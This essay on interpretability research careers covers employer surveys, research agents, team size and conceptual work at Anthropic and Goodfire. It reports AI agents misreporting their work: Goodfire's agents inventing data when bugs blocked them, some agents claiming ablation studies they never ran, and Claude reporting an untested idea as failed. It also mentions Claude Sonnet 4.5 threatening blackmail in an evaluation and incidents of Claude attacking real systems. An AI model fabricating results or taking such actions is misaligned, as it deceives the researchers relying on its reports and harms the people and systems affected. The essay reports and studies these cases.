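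Some employers suggested giving fellows a shared computing cluster and a large codebase to work on together. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. But employers also said that even three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently. A short trial may therefore favour people who start quickly over those who have good judgement but need longer to show it.

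The change between the two studies isn't a measured trend. MATS chose whom to interview, and the second study included more policy organisations. Teichman conducted and analysed all the later interviews and wrote the report, which MATS describes as a synthesis of impressions. The report doesn't include the number of people who made each point. MATS runs a training programme, which gives it an interest in what employers think training should provide, but also means it knows many of them well.

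Existing organisations also may not know what the field needs. A commenter on the 2024 study compared asking them about Connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Predictions about future needs are even less reliable. The 2024 predictions didn't consistently point in the same direction, and when MATS published its second study, it hadn't formally checked how well the first had held up.

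### Agents that run experiments

Much of the change that employers expected has since happened, at least for writing code. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers increasingly direct and review the work. The figure covers the whole company, so the interpretability team's share could be higher or lower. It also doesn't measure who decided what to build or who noticed mistakes in the code.

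Agents have done impressive interpretability work when they had a clear number to improve. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, for example, David Chanin describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on artificial data with about 16,000 known features and leaving it to run overnight. Claude repeatedly came up with an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and reported the result. A training run took about 20 minutes on one GPU, so each GPU could complete about 24 in eight hours.

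The measure was the F1 score, which combines how many real cases of a feature the SAE catches with how many of its detections are correct. A perfect score is 1. Claude had raised the score from 0.88 to 0.95 by morning, and to 0.97 within another day, with a few hints from Chanin. This matched the score of a probe that had been the benchmark's practical upper limit. For one improvement, Claude found a 2010 paper online that Chanin hadn't known about and adapted its method to SAEs.

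Conerly and colleagues did similar work at Anthropic when they lowered the sparse autoencoder's loss. Agents now seem able to do much of this work, so it has become a weaker reason to hire a specialist.

But Claude also made a mistake that a careful researcher might have caught. In one experiment, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, and Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the error only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. Claude also tended to keep building on its first successes instead of trying something very different.

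Nor is it clear that the improvements work on real language models. Chanin's early results were mixed, and testing a single change properly could easily cost more than $1,000. A commenter who had automated research on probes warned that agents can also mistake luck for progress. If an agent tries 100 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of looking good by accident, the chance that at least one will look good is

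$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

A researcher can guard against this by testing the winner on data the agent has never used. Someone still has to think of doing that, and to avoid reusing the same test data after every disappointing result.

Goodfire saw similar errors in a wider range of experiments. Its *You and Your Research Agent*, from October 2025, describes Scribe, an agent that runs experiments in a notebook. In one test, Goodfire gave Scribe a genomics model, an SAE and the *E. coli* genome, and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe found a feature that responds to a type of RNA. Researchers had already reported this feature in a paper on the model.

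But Goodfire's agents were too optimistic. When a bug stopped them from getting real data, they sometimes made some up. They described weak results as meaningful, or picked out the one input in a hundred that supported a claim. They also accepted 100% accuracy when a more experienced person would have suspected a bug. An agent writing software can run tests to check that a new feature works, but there is no comparable test for whether an experiment's conclusion is true.

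*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, gives a more serious example. Some research agents claimed to have run *ablation studies*, which remove part of a system to find out what it does, but their code showed that they hadn't. Anyone who read only the report would have been misled. The talk presents a second agent that checks whether the research followed its plan, the experiments can be repeated and the findings extend to new cases. But the checking agents also make things up, and there aren't yet good tools for evaluating them.

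### Can agents interpret their own measurements?

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of AI model and software on a task much like finding the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Each agent received a concept, such as cats or Portuguese text, and an SAE with 131,072 features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The agent could write short passages and measure which features they activated. It then had to choose the one feature that best represented the concept. Every agent tried each of 20 concepts three times.

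The researchers compared the agents' choices with reference features, some taken from public steering examples and others chosen through standard expert methods. They scored each choice on how strongly it responded compared with the SAE's other features, how well it separated the concept from similar text, and how well it steered the model. The best agent, which used Kimi K3, averaged 65.8, against 85.6 for the reference features. Agents came closest to the reference features at separating a concept from similar text, where the top agent scored 92.9 against 98.9. At steering, the top agent scored 31.5, against 57.8 for the reference features.

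The steering result probably understates the agents' ability. They could measure activations but couldn't try steering before choosing, and some of the reference features came from examples already known to steer well. A human without a steering tool might have made some of the same mistakes.

The agents are inconsistent at interpreting their measurements. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats. It then tested the feature on the phrase "Copycat killer", which activated it even more. The model correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat", and rejected it. But when the concept was Portuguese, the same model chose a feature with an activation of 3.8 on a Portuguese passage and 4.5 on the English translation, even though the test was a good one and these results ruled the feature out.

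Testing more features didn't reliably improve scores. Opus 5 tested an average of 80 features for each concept, while Kimi K3 tested 32 and scored slightly higher overall. Better models may still close much of the gap, since Tan and colleagues found that agents' scores correlated closely with a general measure of model ability. Stronger models have come out since the September test.

These results help explain why agents haven't ended the shortage of engineers. If a researcher needs two hours to check an experiment properly, they can check 20 in a 40-hour week, whether agents have run 20 or 200. Goodfire had already found that human checking was the main limit on how many experiments its agents could usefully run. Goodfire uses other agents to criticise the results, which helps if they catch errors that the first agent missed.

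More experiments also need more storage, more chips and tighter control over who can use them. In August 2026, Anthropic was still advertising for an interpretability infrastructure engineer, in a posting that listed tools for AI agents. A month later, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions. Anthropic might need fewer engineers for each experiment and still want more overall.

Agents may not need all the tools engineers could build for them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that current mechanistic tools such as activation oracles haven't clearly improved the performance of interpretability agents. Some agents investigate a model just by watching its behaviour. If this continues, teams will have less reason to build special tools for agents, though people may still want the tools to check an agent's conclusions.

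### Do senior engineers gain more than juniors?

The employers MATS interviewed in 2025 said that senior engineers used coding agents far more effectively than juniors. An experienced engineer could see that code was badly designed and tell the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accepted whatever the agent wrote, and someone later had to rewrite it.

In an example on Simon Willison's weblog, an engineer asked an agent to build a rate limiter, which restricts how often people can use a service. The code worked, but it stored its data badly and lacked *jitter*, small random delays that keep programs from all retrying at once. Someone who knew about rate limiters could easily fix these problems, but someone who didn't might discover them only when the service failed under heavy use.

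Collecting activations carries the same risk. An agent could write a check for mislabelled data in seconds, but a beginner may not know to ask for one.

Beginners have gained a lot too. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that language models are poor at matching experts but fairly good at junior-level work, so they make a new field easier to enter. In September 2025 he wrote that one group of MATS participants had been strikingly better than the group six months earlier, and he credited improved models with a good part of the difference. Some of it could also have come from having more applicants to choose from.

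More recent evidence also counts against a strong version of the employers' claim. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) says that starting interpretability research often takes only "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". One of its examples is Zach Goldfine, who was still learning from the ARENA course when he built a system that lets coding agents repeat published experiments. He then used it to rerun a recent Anthropic study of emotion concepts, this time on six open models.

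A beginner would have struggled to do this alone two years earlier. But Goldfine called the result a draft, and Lin and colleagues hoped to see it compared with replications by people. An agent can therefore expand what a beginner attempts much more than what an expert attempts, but the expert may still gain more in work that other people can trust.

None of these accounts settles the matter, because none compares senior and junior people on the same tasks with and without agents. Researchers could run a useful trial by planting errors in some of the agents' code and measuring how many each group found and how quickly they finished. A junior who finishes twice as fast but misses half the errors could slow the team down overall.

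Agents may also make it harder for juniors to become seniors. A team that gives agents all the junior work may get better code now, but it will have fewer people to promote in five years. Agents also need supervision. Chanin compared Claude to a very fast, extremely smart master's student who needs some guidance, and guiding an agent takes up hours that a senior researcher could spend with human students.

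### Choosing between systems skills and research judgement

What a student should learn depends on which kinds of judgement agents acquire. If agents' code still needs an experienced reviewer, systems skills will stay valuable, but mainly for finding faults and choosing designs. A student could prepare by building one small pipeline largely by hand, from saving activations to training an SAE, and then rebuilding it with an agent. Having made many of the usual mistakes, the student would know where to look for them in the agent's version.

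The next step would be a job working on a large production system, even outside AI safety. Anthropic's April 2026 job posting shows that such experience can lead to interpretability without any research background. But a student who began work now would not have the five years of experience that Goodfire asked of its engineering fellows until late 2031. By then, if the employers interviewed in 2025 were right, demand for junior technical work would already have fallen.

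If agents become good at judging code but remain poor at judging research, a student should put research first. Nanda's short projects are good practice because agents can do much of the programming while the student decides what to test and whether to believe the answer. Writing down a prediction before each experiment would help, as would looking for a bug whenever the result seems too good. A mentor would help more than another programming course, because a mentor can point out a poor question before the student spends a month on it.

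Agents may also learn to judge research. If they do, neither choice offers much job security, and the remaining jobs may involve deciding how much evidence a company needs before it trusts an agent's report on a new model. Someone who understands both the code and the experiment would be better prepared for that than someone who understands only one.

For a student who has to choose now between research judgement and systems work, research judgement is the better place to start. Practising it on small models takes little compute, and agents' errors in 2026 were often in interpretation. But the student still needs some systems work. Claude's failed experiment looked like evidence against an idea until someone asked whether the code had run.

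## Whether conceptual work is being crowded out

A student who puts research judgement first needs someone willing to fund their work. Supporters of the concepts-first view worry that the large teams will fund less and less conceptual work, because their hires, chips and attention go to scaling up their existing methods. Supporters of the specialist view can reply that the same engineering reveals new puzzles and makes ideas quicker to test.

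### What would count as crowding out

Engineering *crowds out* conceptual work if less conceptual work gets done than would have been done without the engineering effort. Conceptual work can grow while its share of the field falls, so a falling share isn't enough to show crowding out.

Suppose a field grows from 50 people to 200 over a few years, and the number doing conceptual work rises from 20 to 50. Their share falls from 40% to 25%, even though their number more than doubles. Whether engineering crowded out any conceptual work depends on how the field would have grown without engineering. The last two rows of this table give two invented possibilities.

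| | People in the field | Doing conceptual work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Later, with the engineering effort | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Later, without it: slow growth | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Later, without it: fast growth | 150 | 60 | 40% |

In the slow-growth case, results that depended on engineering attracted most of the new money. As a result, 18 more people did conceptual work than would have without engineering, even though conceptual work's share fell. In the fast-growth case, funders were worried about AI and would have paid for a large field anyway. The number of conceptual researchers rose by 30, but it would have risen by 40 without engineering.

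Nobody can observe the last two rows. A count of papers shows only what happened, so interpreting it also requires knowing the reasons teams give for their choices and what particular projects needed.

### How engineering could displace ideas or produce them

The simplest way engineers could crowd out conceptual work is by taking places on a team that could otherwise go to conceptual researchers. This matters less when the number of places isn't fixed, and Anthropic was adding both engineers and scientists in January 2026. Conceptual researchers also had trouble getting hired for other reasons, since few of the employers MATS interviewed in 2024 wanted Connectors without a record of good ideas.

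Competition for chips affects some conceptual work much more than the rest. A theorist working with a one-layer model needs hardly any computing power, but one who wants to test a new definition on a production model may need the same chips as a safety audit that has a deadline.

Prestige is harder to measure. Getting a model to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge makes a better story than defining a feature, and young researchers may choose their topics with that in mind.

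Teams can also get attached to their tools. A group that has spent a year building an SAE pipeline will tend to ask questions that SAEs can answer. Google DeepMind's team did change course after deciding that its measure of progress had taught it little, but by then it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs.

Engineering can also give theorists something to explain. While tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's team found that many of the connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. The team suspected that these were interference weights, the side effects of superposition that Olah had listed among his five hurdles, but had no further evidence. Three researchers took up the question in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), using a one-layer transformer in which they could study how the connections combine to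 produce the model's behaviour. They scored each connection by how much it changes the model's output and whether the change helps or hurts.

Better infrastructure should also free researchers' time. In the hypothetical ten-week project, engineers saved four weeks, which a scientist could spend on theory or use to start another project of the same kind sooner. Scientists will probably start the next project if their team judges them by the projects they finish.

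### Anthropic's publications since 2021

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on a site called Transformer Circuits. The site's feed gives a title, a date and usually a one-line summary for each item from December 2021 to 6 July 2026, and the team has published at least three more since. A simple rule sorts them by their main product:

- *Conceptual:* a definition, a theory, an essay on what to look for, or an experiment on a toy model meant to clarify an idea.
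- *Methodological:* a technique or a tool. This includes techniques that the team had tried only on a very small model, such as the SAE in the one-layer paper.
- *Applied:* a report of what such techniques found in a full-sized model, or of how well they did at a practical task.

The count leaves out 20 issues of *Circuits Updates*, which mix all three kinds. It also leaves out a set of exercises, a set of recorded talks and the December 2026 note on the team's priorities.

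| Year | Conceptual | Methodological | Applied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2022 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2024 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2025 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 2026 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The share of publications that were conceptual fell from 67% (8 of 12) in 2021 to 2023 to 18% (4 of 22) in 2024 to 2026. The 2026 row may be missing a paper or two from the second half of the year, but that is too few to explain the drop.

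The number of conceptual papers also halved, from eight to four, but that result depends heavily on the rule for classifying them. Three of the papers counted as applied use large models to make general claims about how language models work. Two came out in October 2025, one on the geometry behind a counting task and one on introspection, and the third, on a global workspace, came out in July 2026. Counting those three as conceptual would bring the later total to seven, almost the same as in the earlier period.

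The team has also changed where it publishes its ideas. Anthropic described two of the early eight as informal notes. A similar note would now probably go into *Circuits Updates*, as Olah's five hurdles did in 2024, and so would not be counted.

So Anthropic may be publishing about as much conceptual work as before, or somewhat less. But its interpretability team grew from five people when Trenton Bricken joined to 17 by April 2024, so its conceptual output per person has almost certainly fallen. If the extra people would have joined anyway, this looks like the fast-growth case in the invented example.

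The drop in conceptual work may have a more innocent explanation than crowding out. The early papers developed the theory of superposition, and an obvious next step was to build tools to extract the features. Researchers who have just produced a promising theory should spend some time testing it. The drop would be more worrying if it continued after the theory ran into trouble, as the theory arguably has since 2025.

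The pressure to be useful soon, rather than engineering, could also explain any crowding out of conceptual work. In the December note, Lindsey attributes the team's shift away from its long-term plan to the needs of present-day safety work, such as investigating incidents in which Claude attacked real systems. A theorist's project could lose out to such an investigation even if the team employed no infrastructure engineers. The note still lists basic science of model cognition and generalisation among the team's current directions.

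An account from a researcher who left because a team wouldn't fund a theoretical project would be more direct evidence than a count of papers. Neel Nanda's change of topic is well documented, but his reasons were different. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no neurons, which is about as conceptual as this research gets. Four years later Nanda was leading Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic projects. He and his colleagues attributed this turn to disappointing results from SAEs and a lack of clear tests of progress. If anything, they were reacting against an emphasis on scale.

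### What the workspace paper needed

The 2026 papers make it possible to ask how much large infrastructure a new concept requires. In July, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper on whether a language model has anything that works like a global workspace. They took no position on whether models have experiences. Global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, holds that the brain has many specialised systems working separately, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that many of them can read.

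They first set out what would count as finding a workspace. The model should be able to report what is in the workspace, put things there when asked, reason with them and use the same item for many tasks, while routine processing goes on elsewhere. Then they looked for representations that the model could report and tested whether these had the other properties.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer $\ell$ it uses one matrix:

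$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation for that token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. Averaging over many tokens and prompts removes effects specific to one context. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and passes the result through the model's usual last step, which turns activations into word scores.

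One test described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

In another test, researchers divided the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the workspace and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. When they asked Claude to think of an item from a category, then swapped in the inside part of a different item's representation, the new item reached the model's top five answers 59% of the time. When they swapped the outside part instead, this happened 5% of the time.

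The lens itself needed very little data. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, or 128,000 tokens in all, while Goodfire harvested 3 billion from Kimi K2. But counting tokens makes the lens look cheaper than it was, because the program has to work backwards through the model once for every number in an activation. Anthropic doesn't publish how wide Claude's activations are. At the width assumed earlier for Kimi K2, the calculation would be

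$$1{,}000 \times 128 \times 7{,}168 \approx 918 \text{ million}$$

token-passes, nearly a third as many as in Goodfire's harvest. With ten prompts it would be about 9 million, and ten prompts were already enough to beat the two older lenses that the researchers compared it with. The storage is trivial either way. Each layer's matrix would take up about 103 MB, against 33 TB for Goodfire's compressed activations.

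This fits Neel Nanda's assessment that the lens is "fairly cheap", even for the most advanced models. His assessment is one of the outside comments Anthropic invited on the paper, published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Nanda reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose weights fit on one 80 GB GPU. He found the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming, but wasn't convinced of all the finer details.

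The full paper needed much more than the lens. Mateusz Piotrowski built infrastructure to compute it efficiently, and Ben Thompson and David Abrahams trained the SAEs and transcoders used in several experiments. The team thanks Anthropic's training and inference departments for supporting its work on production models. Infrastructure was most useful for the safety results, including one about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that nobody could have learned from an open model. Claude read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When researchers removed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which it otherwise never did in this test.

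The idea and the first code came from the same small group. Gurnee and Jack Lindsey conceived the method and ran early experiments, and Piotrowski and Gurnee wrote the first version of the code. This seems to fit the combined-role view better than the view that a theorist hands a specification to an engineer. The theory came from neuroscience, so Anthropic did not have to develop it.

Outside theorists benefited from the team's capacity too. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey in May and June 2026. They pointed out that information should enter a true workspace suddenly, in an all-or-nothing way, and proposed ways to test this. Anthropic added an experiment with ambiguous evidence. The early layers represented the ambiguity, but the workspace soon settled on one possibility. The paper came out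 on 6 July, so the two neuroscientists got at least a partial test of their theory in a production model within weeks. Most theorists can't expect that kind of help, but it is the best recent example of engineering helping conceptual work.

### What Goodfire's geometry series needed

Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series*, which began in May 2026, challenges the usual view of features as separate directions in a model's activations. If a model represents the days of the week as a ring, a list of separate directions won't show that shape. The researchers want methods that look for curves and surfaces.

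The first example in Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* needs almost no infrastructure. The researchers trained a small model on a simulated car in a valley. Given a picture of the car and an instruction to accelerate left or right, the model predicts the next picture. Its activations for different positions of the car lie along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the picture became garbled or the car jumped to a different place.

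Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line. The example shows clearly why that can fail, and a student could rebuild it on a laptop.

The next step used a language model, but still a fairly small one. A companion paper, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and Kowal, 2026), links the shape of a model's representations to the shape of its behaviour. In its case study, Goodfire asks Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. The model takes up 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter.

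Large SAEs were useful mainly because they failed in an informative way. The researchers found a curve on which a language model arranges words by how their endings sound, with perfect rhymes for "-ore" at one end and poor rhymes such as "wire" at the other. An SAE had split this curve into 23 features, whose automatic labels included words beginning with "Port", the word "correlation" and legal terms such as "Petitioner". Someone reading those labels one at a time would be unlikely to guess that the features were related to rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues suspected the same kind of shattering in the models' representation of numbers.

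Goodfire found the rhyming curve with an automated search and is developing research agents to study the computations on such shapes at scale. The researchers hope that a big enough collection of examples will let people work out general laws. The car example suggests that conceptual progress doesn't always require scale, since one toy model was enough to show what was wrong with straight lines.

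The series is also evidence against the idea that teams can't give up tools they have invested in. Goodfire had invested heavily in SAEs, and in February 2026 it described its trillion-parameter harvesting system. In May its researchers explained what SAEs miss, though they still called SAEs valuable, and in November the company published two more papers in favor of studying neurons directly. It may help that the harvesting system collects activations, which almost any new method will need, whereas a team whose main asset was a set of trained SAEs would have more to lose.

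These two projects are a biased sample, because ideas that needed too much infrastructure to test never became papers. Still, neither needed petabytes of data or thousands of chips to get started, although establishing the new concepts in a production model took far more resources than first trying them.

### Large and small teams in other sciences

Many sciences have moved towards bigger teams. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (*Nature*, 2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that smaller teams tended to disrupt their fields with new ideas, while larger teams tended to develop existing ones.

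The measure of disruption looks at what later papers cite. As AcaWiki's summary sets out, the formula is

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_j$ is the number that cite both, and $n_k$ is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. $D$ is 1 if all of these later papers are in the first group and −1 if they are all in the second.

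Critics have since objected that the score depends on citation habits as well as originality. Suppose that 40 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 40 cite only the references. The score is (40 − 20) / 100, or 0.2. If the researchers had added one famous textbook to their reference list, another 300 papers that cite the textbook but not the new paper might enter the calculation. The score would then fall to (40 − 20) / 400, or 0.05, even though the paper's ideas had not changed. If large teams write longer reference lists or cite more popular work, they will look less disruptive than they are.

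The effect appears even between teams of one and ten people, according to John Walsh, who studies science and innovation and whose point is reported in The Conversation. Walsh suggests that small teams take more chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake.

That explanation could apply to interpretability, because a failed project wastes more work when it involves an engineer's pipeline and a deadline, so a large team has reason to choose safer questions. But the number of names on a paper doesn't reliably show how many people had the idea. Elhage and colleagues' paper on tiny transformers had 25 authors, four of them marked as core infrastructure contributors. Turner and colleagues' 2026 paper on a one-layer model had three authors. In this small comparison, Anthropic's conceptual teams shrank while its research grew.

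Citation scores also take years to settle, and the interpretability papers in question are at most five years old. More importantly, the study compares the work of large and small teams but doesn't show that large teams reduce the amount of work small teams do, which is what crowding out means. A field can have both kinds of team, and Jason Owen-Smith, an outside researcher quoted in The Scientist, argued that science needs a mix.

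The study is more directly relevant to funding decisions. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, James Evans advises funders to "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and pay for many small, largely separate projects, most of which will fail. Anthropic instead believes in having a single team work on a few large efforts. If Evans is right, a funder that wants new concepts should support groups outside the large companies, even if those companies aren't crowding anyone out.

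### How teams try to protect conceptual work

One way to protect conceptual work is to give someone other than the manager responsibility for the research. In a January 2026 job posting for a manager, Anthropic describes the manager working with a research lead who has no management duties. The manager sets high standards for the speed and quality of execution, looks after people's careers and runs hiring. The two share decisions about direction and planning. This should leave at least one senior person with time to think about research questions. But the research lead shares responsibility for execution, so they can't ignore deadlines. It isn't known whether the arrangement has led to more conceptual work.

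A large team can also make room for conceptual work by setting up a small group with its own purpose. In April 2024, Anthropic announced an experimental working group on model architectures that would be easier to interpret. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn gave *layer normalisation* as an example of the problem. This routine rescaling step inside transformers complicates the analysis of circuits, and the team had spent years trying to get rid of it. The group was to be smaller than the three main interpretability groups and to belong partly to the pretraining department, which could build the group's ideas into real models.

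No title or one-line summary in the Transformer Circuits feed since then mentions a new architecture. The group may have failed or dissolved, or Anthropic may be keeping its results secret because it uses them to build Claude. OpenAI researchers published work of this kind in 2025, on weight-sparse transformers.

Informal publication has the clearest record of making room for conceptual work. Anthropic asks readers to treat *Circuits Updates* like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, so a researcher can share an idea without spending months turning it into a paper. Interference weights are the best example of an idea shared this way leading to further research. Olah listed them as a hurdle in the July 2024 issue, the team published a toy model of them a year later, and Turner and colleagues published a study of them in a real but tiny language model in August 2026.

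Also in the April 2024 issue, Olah, Templeton and two colleagues proposed that a feature has two sides: it represents something about the input, and it has some effect on the output. They suggested training SAEs so that both sides are sparse, instead of only the first. They tried this briefly on a one-layer transformer and found the features about as good as before. They wrote that they might not return to the idea for a few months and invited others to take it up in the meantime. The Claude 3 Sonnet paper, with Templeton as lead author, came out less than four weeks later. The researchers don't say why the idea had to wait, but this is roughly what we would expect to see if other work were crowding it out.

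Big projects have also revived old ideas. In the July 2025 issue, Olah restated the 2021 mathematical framework in terms of features, which the team couldn't yet extract when it wrote the original. He could do so partly because of the engineering done since then.

These notes have become rarer. Anthropic published eight issues in 2024, seven in 2025, and only three in 2026, counting those in the feed and the later October issue. Each 2026 issue contains a single short update, while the April 2024 issue contained nine updates. The October 2026 update comes from a fellowship project.
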